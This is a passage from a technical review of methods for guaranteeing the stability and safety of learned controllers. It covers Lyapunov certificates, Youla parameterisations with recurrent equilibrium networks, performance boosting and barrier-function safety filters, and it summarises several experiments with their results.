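| Method | Plant (state variables) | Certified volume | Time | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Pendulum (2) | 505 | 1.7 min training, 2 s check | 239, with a 33 s check |
| Shi and colleagues | Planar quadrotor (6) | 54 | 1.5 h training, 49 s check | 3.3, with a 1.1 h check |
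| Shi and colleagues | Quadrotor with estimated state (8) | 0.0000011 | 2 h training, 0.8 h check | 0.0000000067, with an 8.9 h check |
| Li and colleagues | Cart-pole (4) | 306 | 21 h check | 0.93 |
| Wei and colleagues | Cart-pole (4) | 0.48 | 14 s check | 0.02 with LQR |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Pendulum (2) | 132 | 4.3 min in total | 60 in 2.6 min with a quadratic V |
| Harapanahalli and Coogan | Segway (3) | 0.0015 | 2.5 min in total | 0.158 in 46 min with FI-ODE |
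| Harapanahalli and Coogan | 28 vehicles (56) | chosen in advance | 25 min in total | none |

### Is the objective now the specification?

A loss built from the right inequality corrects the misranking of the two learners, but it is still an average, which can become very small while violations remain. In every trial where Li and colleagues stopped after their first stage, all sampled runs of the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor converged, but a gradient search still found violations of the Lyapunov condition. Those loops may well have been stable, but their stability had not been proved.

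Whether zero loss is a proof depends on what each term covers. If no term can be negative, their average is zero only when every term is zero. When the terms measure violations at sampled points, there could still be violations at the states between them. But zero loss proves the condition holds if the terms are proven bounds on the violation over boxes or faces that together cover everything the condition requires. The algorithm of Harapanahalli and Coogan stops training at the first step where all the bounds have the right sign, and needs no separate check. Shi and colleagues use terms of the same kind, but up to 6% of their boxes were still unproved when training ended, so their guarantee comes from the verifier they run afterwards.

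Even then, the specification corresponds to a single value of the loss, zero. Reducing the loss from 1 to 0.001 does not prove that the specification holds, and a positive loss does not prove that it fails, as the earlier example of a good controller with a loss of 0.28 showed. The term that enlarges the region remains an ordinary objective. Shi and colleagues switch it off once a chosen share of randomly sampled states lies in the level set, but both that share and the term's weight must be tuned.

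## Can the architecture guarantee stability whatever it is trained for?

A designer can choose the form of the controller so that every setting of its parameters stabilises the plant, instead of training a controller until a certificate holds. The reward, the data and the optimiser then affect how well the loop performs, but not whether it is stable.

For controllers of the form u = −kx in the running example, one formula is enough:

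k = 1.2 + tanh(θ).

Whatever the parameter θ, k lies between 0.2 and 2.2, so the loop is stable. If the objective is the discounted cost with γ = 0.5, the optimal gain is 0.144, which would make the loop unstable. Gradient descent on θ then pushes k towards 0.2 without reaching it, so the loop stays stable, but only barely. A designer who wants the state to shrink by at least 10% a step can use k = 1.2 + 0.9 tanh(θ) instead.

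This formula covers only controllers whose output is proportional to the state. The Youla parameterisation, which Youla and Kučera each published in the mid-1970s, covers every linear controller that stabilises a linear plant. Later work extended it to nonlinear controllers.

### Reacting only to surprises

Let the base controller supply −0.3x and the learned part add v, so that with a gust w the loop is x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + v(t) + w(t). If v depends on x, the learned part closes a second loop, and v = 0.2x is enough to make the state grow by 10% a step. In the Youla construction, the learned part receives only the surprise, the difference between the measured state and the predicted one:

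e(t) = x(t) − [1.2x(t−1) + u(t−1)] = w(t−1).

The controller's past actions are known, so their effect cancels and the surprise e is just the last gust, or x(0) at the start. Call the learned part Q, so that v = Q(e). Q's output doesn't affect its input, so Q creates no new feedback loop. If Q is stable, bounded gusts produce a bounded v, and the base loop then keeps x bounded.

Even a badly chosen Q keeps the system stable. If gusts never exceed b, v = 100e performs terribly but still keeps the state within 1,010b in the long run. A good choice is v = −0.9e, which cancels what remains of each gust one step later, so the state never exceeds b after the first step.

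The restriction to surprises excludes no stabilising gain. The controller u = −kx corresponds to a Q with one memory variable q:

q(t) = (1.2 − k) q(t−1) + e(t), v(t) = −(k − 0.3) q(t).

Here q reproduces x, and Q is stable exactly when k stabilises the plant. Matching the learner with gain 0.15 would require a Q whose memory grows by 5% a step, so no stable Q can match it.

Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021), in *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*, derive the general version. The plant is x(t+1) = Ax + Bu + d with measurement y = Cx + n, where A, B and C are matrices, d is a disturbance and n is noise. An observer keeps an estimate x̂ of the state and corrects it with the surprise e = y − Cx̂:

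x̂(t+1) = Ax̂ + Bu + Le, u = −Kx̂ + Q(e).

The designer picks K and L so that A − BK and A − LC are stable, for example with an LQG design. Subtracting the observer's equation from the plant's gives the estimation error x̃ = x − x̂:

x̃(t+1) = (A − LC)x̃ + d − Ln.

The action has dropped out, because the plant and the observer both receive it. Putting u into the plant's equation gives

x(t+1) = (A − BK)x + BKx̃ + BQ(e) + d.

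Influence runs one way, from the disturbances to the estimation error, then to the surprise, and then through Q to the state. Because each stage is stable, the whole chain is stable.

Conversely, any controller that stabilises the plant can be written as the base controller plus a stable Q. This Q runs the controller on the observer instead of the plant and outputs the difference between the controller's action and the base controller's. The observer obeys the plant's equations, with surprises in place of disturbances, so the controller stabilises it too, and this Q is stable.

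"Stable" has a strong meaning in these proofs. A system is contracting if any two runs with the same inputs approach each other exponentially:

|x(t) − x′(t)| ≤ βα^t |x(0) − x′(0)|, with α < 1.

The proofs also require the response to disturbances to have a finite Lipschitz constant. Asymptotic stability concerns one target, whereas in a contracting loop the effect of the starting state fades wherever the loop operates. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that learned controllers need the stronger property because they will meet conditions absent from their training data.

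### Networks that are stable for every weight

Q has to be a stable system with memory, and an ordinary recurrent network is unstable for some of its weights. The stable weights also form an awkward set. Take the two matrices

M₁ = [0.5, 2; 0, 0.5] and M₂ = [0.5, 0; 2, 0.5],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Both have only the eigenvalue 0.5, but their average has an eigenvalue of 1.5, so a straight path between two stable settings can cross unstable ones. One earlier method therefore solved a semidefinite programme at every gradient step to move the weights back into a stable set.

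Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, avoid this step. Leaving out constant terms, a recurrent equilibrium network (REN) with memory q, neurons h, input e and output v is

h = σ(G₁q + G₂h + G₃e), q(t+1) = F₁q + F₂h + F₃e, v = H₁q + H₂h + H₃e,

where σ is a function such as tanh. The neurons h appear on both sides of the first equation, so the network has to solve for the values that balance it, which is the "equilibrium" in the name. If G₂ lets each neuron depend only on earlier ones, the network can compute them in order, and ordinary deep networks are a special case.

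Training adjusts a list of numbers θ, which a smooth formula converts into these matrices. The formula makes the REN contracting and Lipschitz for every θ, so standard gradient descent works without projections or stability penalties. This is called an unconstrained parameterisation, and tanh(θ) was an example for a single gain. Revay and colleagues compare the idea to writing a matrix as VVᵀ, which is positive semidefinite for every V. Wang, Barbara and colleagues prove that a large enough REN can approximate any contracting and Lipschitz Q as closely as desired, for inputs of bounded size.

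A Youla controller with a REN as its Q, called a Youla-REN, is therefore stable at every stage of training, including with its random initial weights, provided the weights stay fixed during each run. Changing the weights during a run can cause instability even if each set of weights is stable on its own. For example, M₁ and M₂ are each stable, but a system that alternates between them multiplies some states by about 4.5 every two steps. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026) adds conditions on the network's gain to preserve stability when the weights are updated during operation.

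### Three experiments

Barbara and colleagues tested the Youla-REN in simulation on three problems where ordinary training tends to produce unstable loops. The first has a reward that takes no account of the state. Without disturbances, the plant is

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₃, ẋ₂ = x₁² − x₂ − 2x₁x₃ + x₃, ẋ₃ = −x₂ + u,

with noisy measurements of x₂ and x₃. The cost is |u| plus a heavy charge for exceeding a soft limit, so the cheapest policy is to do nothing. Small deviations then die out, but a run from (2, −2, 2) grows without bound. The base controller, u = x₂ − 1.5x₃, cancels the −x₂ in the last equation, so that x₃ decays and the other two variables follow it. The trained Youla-REN cost much less than the base controller. It kept the action near zero and mostly within the limit, and the loop remained stable although the cost gave no reward for that.

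The second experiment used Doyle's 1978 plant, whose optimal regulator has almost no stability margin. Barbara and colleagues trained on runs of 100 seconds and tested on longer ones. They designed the base LQG controller for a disturbance variance of 10 but trained with a variance of 1,000. For comparison, they also trained residual policies, which add a learned correction to the same base controller but compute it from the measurement y instead of the surprise. This correction was also a REN, so both kinds of policy had a stable learned part.

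The Youla-RENs converged smoothly to nearly the optimal cost. The residual policies never got near that cost, varied widely between random starts and were sometimes unstable during training. Two of them, saved after 1,500 and 4,000 rounds of training, had a lower cost than the base controller over the training horizon, but their costs diverged in longer tests. In the running example, the correction v = 0.11x also causes an instability that a short test could miss, because the state grows by only 1% a step. The system stays stable if the same correction is applied to the surprise instead, as v = 0.11e.

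The result does not remove Doyle's objection, because a controller with nearly the optimal cost may also have nearly as thin a margin.

The third experiment addressed model error, using a linearised cart-pole with a 10-metre pole whose mass could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kg, while the base controller assumed 0.2 kg. A wrong model brings back the second loop that the Youla construction removes. Suppose the running example's true growth factor is 1.25 but the observer assumes 1.2. The surprise is then 0.05x(t−1) + w(t−1), so Q reacts weakly to the state. The base loop now shrinks the state by 5% a step, so it can amplify v by a factor of up to 20 in x, but only up to 0.05 × 20 = 1 in the surprise. By the small-gain theorem, a loop is stable if its total amplification is below 1, so any Q that amplifies its input by less than 1 keeps this loop stable. A residual correction acts on x itself,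 so its gain would have to stay below 0.05 for the same guarantee.

Barbara and colleagues limited the REN's gain in this way, with a filter that allowed stronger reactions at higher frequencies. With their settings, the Youla-REN could react about 230 times as strongly as a residual version with the same kind of guarantee, which performed far worse. The Youla-REN was stable and close to optimal over the whole range of masses. Its cost nearly matched that of a time-invariant LQG controller that knew the true mass, which suggests that the network had learned to adapt to the pole.

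They also trained residual policies with no limit on the gain, using an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network. These performed well at most masses but were unstable with light poles, where the motion stayed close to the Youla-REN's during the training horizon and diverged soon afterwards. LSTM policies with no base controller sometimes reached a similar cost after much longer training, but also became unstable in long tests. Barbara and colleagues acknowledge that longer training runs and more tuning might produce stabilising policies of this kind. Two of the three plants are linear and the third has only three state variables, so the experiments provide little evidence about walking robots.

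### When the strongest guarantee fails

For nonlinear plants, the action may no longer cancel out of the estimation error. Barbara and colleagues give the example

x(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| + u(t) + w(t), x̂(t+1) = 0.5|x̂(t)| + u(t), u = min(2.5 − 5e, 0),

where e = x − x̂ (a reference signal in the original is set to zero here). The plant is contracting, the observer is contracting and Q is Lipschitz. But the error changes by the rule e(t+1) = 0.5|x| − 0.5|x̂| + w, which depends on the signs of x and x̂ and therefore on past actions. With a constant disturbance of 2, a run with x = 0 and x̂ = −1 at the start settles at −1.44. A run that starts from x = −1 and x̂ = 0 ends up cycling through about 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3, so the loop is not contracting.

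The state nevertheless stays bounded. For any u, the error in this example cannot exceed 4 in the long run, because each step halves its largest possible size and adds at most 2. Barbara and colleagues prove a general version, called d-tube contraction, in which two runs with the same inputs approach each other to within a distance proportional to the largest disturbance, and converge if the disturbances are zero.

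| Plant and sensors | What every stable Q guarantees | Which controllers the form covers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, part of the state measured | A contracting loop | All that give a contracting loop |
| Nonlinear, whole state measured exactly | A contracting loop | All that give a contracting loop |
| Nonlinear, part of the state measured, with disturbances | A d-tube contracting loop | All that give a contracting loop, if the observer and base controller have a standard form |

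The state is measured exactly in the example, so an observer that predicted from the last measurement would restore contraction. When only part of the state is measured, the designer can instead limit the gain of Q, as in the cart-pole experiment.

### What the designer has to supply

The construction needs a base controller and an observer, and designing them may be most of the work for a complex robot. Furieri (2026), in *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback*, weakens the requirement on the base controller. For plants in which the action enters linearly, a gain that stabilises the plant linearised at the target is enough, and engineers compute such gains routinely. The resulting form covers every smooth controller that makes nearby states converge exponentially. But it guarantees only that some region of attraction exists, and that region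 may be too small to be useful.

Another way to build in stability requires a known Lyapunov function instead of an observer. *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020) adds a final layer that moves the network's output to an action that makes this function fall fast enough. In the running example with V(x) = |x| and a required fall of 10%, the layer would keep u between −2.1x and −0.3x for positive x.

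Each of these guarantees depends on how accurate the model is. In *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability*, Min, Richards and Azizan (2023) learn the plant's equations, a controller and a Lyapunov function together, and correct the learned equations wherever the Lyapunov function would not fall. The learned model is then stable under the learned controller even with random weights, before any training, so its stability alone is little evidence that the real plant will be stable. The real plant is guaranteed to come within a distance r of the target only if the model's errors and the gaps between data points are small enough, and the permitted error shrinks roughly as r².

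The Youla idea can also help to obtain the model. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni et al., 2026) reverses the idea and parameterises all the plants that a given controller stabilises. An engineer who recorded data while that controller was running can then limit the search to models consistent with the loop having been stable.

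Finally, the proof that the form covers every stabilising controller assumes that Q can be any stable system. A REN of fixed size cannot represent every stable system, so the controllers it can produce may not include the best stabilising one.

### Performance boosting, and limits on the state

A parallel line of work, called performance boosting, began with state measurements and nonlinear plants that are already stable or have a base controller. In *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems* (2024), the controller uses a copy of the plant's equations to work out the last disturbance and passes it to a stable network, which supplies the extra action. The designer minimises a cost over a finite horizon, but the loop is stable for all time. This guarantee is weaker than contraction. If the squares of the disturbances have a finite sum, so do those of the states and actions,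 so both the states and the actions fade to zero.

Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses*, extend performance boosting to partial measurements and give conditions under which it tolerates errors in the model. They note that in predictive control the designer usually has to choose a cost that also serves as a Lyapunov function, whereas performance boosting allows any cost, such as a penalty for coming close to another robot.

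Stability puts no fixed limit on how far or how fast the state moves before it settles. Giacomelli, Saccani and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems*, therefore add limits on states and actions to the training. Their algorithm keeps a separate copy of each simulated run and repeats three steps:

1. Adjust the network to lower the cost and bring the simulated runs closer to their copies.
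2. Move each copy to the nearest sequence that respects the limits, for example by cutting any speed above 0.5 m/s to 0.5 m/s.
3. Update a record of the remaining mismatch, which increases the pressure to remove it in the next round.

The loop is stable whenever training stops, but it may break the limits. Every training run respects the limits if the mismatch disappears, though Giacomelli and colleagues have no proof that it will.

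The test used a simulated robot that has to pass an obstacle and stop at a target without exceeding 0.5 m/s in either direction. The alternative was a cost function with an added penalty for approaching or breaking the limit. The violations below are squared excess speeds, summed over 50 test runs.

| Training method | Violations | Average cost of motion and effort |
|---|---|---|
| Giacomelli and colleagues' algorithm | 0.39 | 470 |
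| Penalty with weight 1 | 1,218 | 242 |
| Penalty with weight 1,000 | 5.56 | 414 |
| Penalty with weight 1,000,000 | 0.75 | 512 |

The new algorithm had the fewest violations without tuning a penalty weight, but the robot moved more cautiously than under the smaller penalties. Because the noise was Gaussian, no controller could have ruled out violations. On a system of three water tanks, the algorithm kept the pump's voltage within its limit in all 20 tests but broke the limit on how fast the voltage may change.

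The architecture can guarantee stability if the disturbances are bounded and the learned part has limited strength. *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (2025) restricts the size of the boosting action for this reason. In the running example, the base controller −0.3x keeps the state within |x| ≤ 1 as long as the learned addition and the gust together never exceed 0.1, the same limit as for copying errors. The restriction also prevents the learned part from reacting strongly, even when it would be safe to do so.

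*Safety-Aware Performance Boosting for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Saccani, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead passes the boosting action through a safety filter that plans ahead and changes the action if necessary. Earlier filters of this kind forced a Lyapunov function to fall at every step, which can rule out a safe detour round an obstacle. The new filter lets the function rise temporarily while the boosting action is large. That action is designed to fade, so the function must eventually start falling again. The paper proves that the loop is stable and always stays within its limits if the model is exact, there are no disturbances, and the filter can find a safe plan at the first step.

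## Can a separate safety layer supply the guarantee?

If a designer cannot prove that a network has a property or build that property into it, they can still check each action before it reaches the plant. A safety filter passes actions that keep the system safe and replaces those that do not. Because the guarantee comes from the filter, the network can be of any kind.

### The smallest change that keeps the system safe

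Let the learned controller propose π(x), and let h be a barrier function for the safe set C. At each step the filter solves the problem

minimise |u − π(x)|² over the available actions u, subject to h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − α) h(x).

If the proposal already meets the condition, the smallest change is no change, and the proposal goes through.

If the run starts in C and the problem has a solution at every state in C, the filtered loop meets the discrete-time barrier condition at every step, so the state never leaves C. This holds for any π, even a network with random weights.

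In the running example, suppose the action is limited to 0.1 in either direction, C is |x| ≤ 0.5 with h(x) = 0.5 − |x|, and α = 0.5. The distance to the boundary may then shrink by at most half in one step. At x = 0.4 the distance is 0.1, so the next state may be at most 0.45. The drift alone would take the state to 0.48, so u must be −0.03 or lower. If the network proposes +0.1, the filter applies −0.03. For x between 0 and 0.5, the rule is u ≤ 0.25 − 0.7x. At x = 0.5 this limit falls to −0.1, which the motor can just deliver, so a permitted action always exists.

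Now let C be the set |x| ≤ 1, with the same rule. At x = 0.8 the distance to the boundary is 0.2, so the next state may be at most 0.9, and the filter accepts u = −0.06. At 0.9 the next state may be at most 0.95, but the drift leads to 1.08, so the rule requires u = −0.13. The motor cannot deliver that, and even at full force the state leaves C two steps later. No choice of inputs from 0.8 could have kept the state in C, because 0.8 is already outside the viability kernel, which ends at 0.5. The set that h describes must lie inside the kernel, and some controller must be able to keep the state in it. Finding such a set is usually the hard part of the design.

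In continuous time, with a plant of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the condition is

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + αh(x) ≥ 0.

This is linear in u, so the filter solves a quadratic programme, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly. With one barrier and no limit on the action there is even a formula, which Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, use. Let η be the left side of the condition when u is the proposal. If η is negative, the filter adds

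−η g(x)ᵀ∇h(x) / |g(x)ᵀ∇h(x)|²,

which brings the left side up to exactly zero.

### Filters that plan ahead or look up the safe set

A predictive safety filter searches for a plan that stays within the limits and whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed action. It does not need a barrier function. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) use such a filter on a simulated drifting car, both during and after training. The learned planner proposes a curvature for the car's path, and the filter looks for a sequence of curvatures that starts near the proposal, changes smoothly, and keeps a model of the car within its limits.

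Planning too few steps ahead can cause the same problem as a badly chosen barrier. From x = 0.8, two steps at full force lead to 0.86 and 0.93, so a two-step plan within |x| ≤ 1 exists even though the run will fail. The standard remedy is to require each plan to end in a set of states where a known controller can keep the system. At the next step, the rest of the plan followed by that controller is still a valid plan, so the filter never runs out of valid plans if its model is exact.

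Reachability-based filters use the worst-moment objective to compute the viability kernel in advance. They allow any proposed action that keeps the next state in that kernel and otherwise apply a backup action. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that exact computation does not scale beyond six continuous state variables, so larger systems need a learned approximation.

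### Does filtering limit what a learner can achieve?

In October 2025, Oh and colleagues proved that a safety filter need not lower the best achievable return, provided it is permissive enough. Their result bears on an objection engineers often raise, that a filter interferes with exploration and leaves the learner with a worse policy. Their "perfect" filter changes an action only when that action would take the state out of the viability kernel Ω, and it then substitutes one that keeps the state in Ω. With this filter, the best return equals that of the best controller that stays in Ω.

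Any policy behind the filter acts as a safe controller, so it cannot earn a higher return than the best safe controller. The best safe controller proposes only safe actions, which the filter leaves unchanged, so it earns the same return with or without the filter.

The theorem also assumes that every training run starts in Ω, that rewards are bounded, and that the plant, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. The same filter must stay on after training. Under these conditions, an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter in place, because the learner can treat the filtered plant as an ordinary plant. A controller allowed to leave Ω may still achieve a higher reward than any safe controller.

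The halving rule in the running example is not perfect in this sense. At x = 0.4, it forbids an action of +0.02, even though that action would take the state to 0.5, where the motor can still hold it. Suppose the reward at each step is x and the discount factor is 0.9. From 0.4, the best return is 4.90 with a perfect filter and 4.82 with the halving rule. A filter that kept |x| below 0.25 would be just as safe, but no run using it could have a return above 2.5. The return lost to filtering therefore depends on how much of Ω the filter excludes.

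Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or circle quickly inside a walled area. The car's observations contain more than 40 numbers, so the team used a learned backup policy and a learned safety value. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by the backup policy, and accepted the action if the car could still come to a safe stop. This filter had no violations in five training runs on each task. A second filter relied on the learned value alone and made errors, though fewer than two unfiltered baselines. Both filters led to final returns at least as high as the baselines'. In the circling task, which rewards driving fast near the walls, the first filter also sped up learning, probably because the learner spent less time on crashes.

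### Different proposals, same action

The theorem describes the best policy but does not ensure that a learner will find it. In the running example at x = 0.4, the halving rule turns every proposal between −0.03 and +0.1 into −0.03, so all these proposals lead to the same next state and reward. If −0.08 were the best action, a learner that proposes +0.05 would see no improvement from trying +0.04.

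Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this "action aliasing" and compare its effect on two ways of training with a filter. In the first, the filter is part of the environment, so the learner observes only its effects. In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy, and training differentiates through it. They prove that both approaches have the same optimal value. For some algorithms with stochastic policies, the individual updates are also identical.

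Putting the filter in the environment and putting it in the policy have different effects when the policy is deterministic. Algorithms for deterministic policies train a critic, a network that estimates the return of each action, and adjust the policy along the critic's slope. When the filter is in the environment, an accurate critic is flat across aliased proposals, which the filter maps to the same action, but an imperfect critic may still have enough slope to guide the policy. When the filter is in the policy, the filter's derivative is zero in the direction of the correction, and improving the critic does not change this. In the experiments, aliasing did more harm to the policies with a built-in filter.

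The usual remedy for a filter in the environment is to subtract w|u − ũ|² from the reward, where u is the proposal, ũ the filtered action and w a weight. In the example, the penalty grows as the proposal moves from −0.03 towards +0.1, so its slope leads the learner back to the permitted actions. The best policy can avoid the penalty by proposing the filtered action itself. When the filter is built into the policy, the penalty does not restore the lost derivative, so Markgraf and colleagues train a second critic that estimates future penalties from the unfiltered proposal. With both approaches corrected in these ways, policies with built-in filters matched or outperformed those with filters in the environment in a range of tasks.

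### Learned filters for large robots

Barrier functions are hard to write down for a robot with dozens of joints, so recent work learns the filter as well. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, did this for a humanoid with 29 joints that must keep out of a protected region, such as the space around a person. Their safety critic Q estimates, for each state and action, the deepest intrusion that would follow if the robot acted as safely as possible from then on. A second network outputs a corrected action ũ, and training minimises

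|ũ − u|² + λ max(0, Q(x, ũ) + δ),

where δ is a small margin and the weight λ grows during training. At run time the filter needs only one pass through this network. Searching over 1,025 sampled actions instead was 18 times slower.

An ordinary filter has no permissible action to select when every action leads to a violation. In that case, the second term in this method is positive for all actions, and with a large λ the minimum lies close to the action with the least predicted harm. After a hard push, the simulated robot gave up its balance and fell away from the protected region.

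With the filter, two of 4,096 simulated walks violated the region constraint, compared with about a fifth without it, and the return was 97% of the unfiltered policy's. When the robot was pushed at the start, 85% of runs had no violations with the filter, compared with 22% without it. Zhang and colleagues state that learning errors leave their controller without a formal guarantee, and their trials on a real humanoid were demonstrations without safety statistics.

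Learning a safety filter usually requires a simulator in which failures are harmless. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) instead fit several models of the plant to a limited set of data. They train the filter inside these models to avoid both failures and regions where the models disagree. The early filter is restrictive, but each round of filtered operation adds data that expands the well-modelled region, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

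Their filter network outputs a vector z of length between 0 and 1, which fixes a boundary between permitted and forbidden actions. With actions scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the permitted ones satisfy

w·a ≥ (2|z| − 1)(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), with w = z/|z|.

For the motor in the running example, z = −0.65 gives a ≤ −0.3, or u ≤ −0.03 in the original units, which is the limit the halving rule set at x = 0.4. The longer z is, the more actions it forbids, so penalizing its length keeps the filter from restricting more than it needs to. On a cart-pole and a simulated two-legged walker, the method had at most about a hundredth as many failures during training as established safe-learning algorithms, with equal or better performance. Because the plants may be subject to unbounded noise, the method is meant to keep them safe with high probability over a finite horizon.

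### Adding the filter before or after training

An engineer could also train a policy without a filter and add one at deployment. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, tested this in a game between two simulated four-legged robots. A robot wins by reaching its opponent's line, and loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a second version, one robot attacks and the other defends. Wu and colleagues trained one policy with a learned filter and four without it, then tested those four with and without the filter.

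| Training | Filter at deployment | Wins, equal roles | Games without a violation, equal roles | Wins, attack and defence | Games without a violation, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the filter | yes | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Run ends at a violation | no | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Run ends at a violation | yes | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | no | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
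| Fixed penalty for violations | yes | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |
| Adaptive penalty | no | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| Adaptive penalty | yes | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |
| Limit on expected violations | no | 37.6% | 65.3% | 22.3% | 46.9% |
| Limit on expected violations | yes | 40.5% | 84.3% | 30.6% | 71.4% |

Adding the filter afterwards mostly made the policies safer, but not much better at the game. In the attack-and-defence version, three of the four policies won less often with it, by 10 to 22 percentage points. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter interrupted them often. The policy trained inside the filter had learned tactics that seldom triggered it. Even so, at least one game in ten included a violation. Against a human opponent, a real robot using the policy trained inside the filter succeeded in 14 of 20 trials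 and had no violation in 17.

Zhang and colleagues found the same effect when they trained the task policy without the filter. On a circling task, the return fell from 19.2 to 9.0. Training a new policy with an already trained filter in place gave 18.5, so the policy and filter need not be trained together. In less demanding tasks, adding a filter afterwards can be enough. On the walking humanoid, a simple barrier filter that adjusted only the velocity commands of an already trained policy reached 99.7% safety with almost the same return as the fully learned system.

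### Safe but stuck

Forward invariance does not require the system to reach its target. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists deadlock and the lack of a permitted action as open problems for barrier filters.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, give an example in which the controller directly sets the velocity of a robot in the plane. The target is the origin, and a round obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred at (0, 3). In a simplified version, the unfiltered controller commands the velocity (−ax₁, −x₂), which brings the robot to the target for any positive a. At (0, 4.5), the top of the obstacle, this velocity points straight down into the obstacle. The filter removes all of it, so the robot stops.

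If the robot touches the obstacle at a small angle θ from the top, its motion along the edge changes θ at the rate (3 − a)θ. When a is below 3, the angle grows, and the robot slides round the obstacle and reaches the target. When a is above 3, the pull towards the line x₁ = 0 is strong enough to bring the robot back to the top, where it stays. In the original example, which weights the two directions 6 to 1, even a run from (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, failed to reach the target.

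Reis and colleagues' controller already included a stability condition, which required a Lyapunov function to decrease. It allowed violations with a penalty, because a detour may require the function to increase. Mestres, Mousavi and Ames (2026), in *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems*, note that adding such a condition to a filter creates a different set of unwanted equilibrium points.

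A stable linear plant with one linear constraint can also fail to converge when a safety filter is added. *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (Kiss, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) reduces every such loop with two state variables to a damped spring with position q and velocity v, under the constraint kq + v + d ≥ 0 with d positive. It proves that if k is positive, every run converges, whatever the rate α in the barrier condition. If k is negative, the filter creates an equilibrium on the constraint boundary, and only some runs converge.

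For k = −0.5 and d = 1, the constraint is v ≥ 0.5q − 1. Beyond q = 2, the constraint requires the mass to keep moving outwards, so no safe controller can bring it back. A safe controller can bring it back from other safe states, but the filter may still let the mass pass q = 2. With light damping (ζ = 0.1), the region of attraction changes shape at α = 0.2955. Below that value, an unstable oscillation surrounds the region, and runs that start just outside it escape. Above that value, the region's boundary consists of runs that end at the unwanted resting point.

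With more state variables, the loop can be stable when the filter is always on and when it is always off, yet fail to settle when the filter switches on and off. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) avoids this switching by deriving an unfiltered controller that is safe and stable by itself, so the filter never has to act.

### Adjusting the controller to its filter

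Chen and colleagues keep the filter active and train the controller to work well with it. For a linear plant ẋ = Ax + Bu with the controller u = −Kx, they adjust the gain K, the rate α and the weights the filter uses to measure the size of a change. The training objective is the distance from the target during and at the end of simulated runs, averaged over sampled starting states. In the simplified obstacle example, lowering a from 6 to below 3 would be enough.

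Training must not make the unfiltered controller unstable in the process. Chen and colleagues express its stability through a Lyapunov function and turn the resulting matrix conditions into inequalities of the form C(θ) ≤ 0, where θ stands for all the adjustable parameters. Their update rule ensures that

C(θ_new) ≤ (1 − c) C(θ_old), with c between 0 and 1.

This is the discrete-time barrier condition with h = −C, applied to the parameters instead of the plant's state. If the first controller stabilises the plant, so does every later one, and training can stop at any point.

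Chen and colleagues tested the method on robots like the one in Reis and colleagues' example. In a round safe area, the initial controller had two unwanted resting points, one of them stable, and training removed both. With one round obstacle outside the target, training replaced a stable resting point with an unstable one. They note that this is the best possible result for a linear controller with such a filter. Some runs pass the obstacle on the left and others on the right, and a run on the line between these two groups can do neither. With five elliptical obstacles in a walled area, training removed three stable resting points, and all sampled runs reached the target.

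The guarantees cover forward invariance and the stability of the unfiltered controller. The evidence that no stable resting point remains comes from two-dimensional simulations rather than a proof, because the training objective that removes such points is an average over sampled starting states.

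## How does each framing guide a design, and is the architecture given or chosen?

A designer can add a safety filter to a finished controller, but usually has to plan for a Lyapunov certificate before training, because the proof needs the plant's equations and a network that a verifier can handle. Early design choices therefore limit which guarantees the finished controller can provide.

Two magnetic controllers were designed from different starting points. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, began with a specification that an iron ball must settle 7 mm from an electromagnet. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, began with a reward for controlling TCV, a Swiss tokamak. A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel where magnetic fields hold a hot plasma for fusion research.

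| Decision | Levitated ball, from a specification | Tokamak, from an objective |
|---|---|---|
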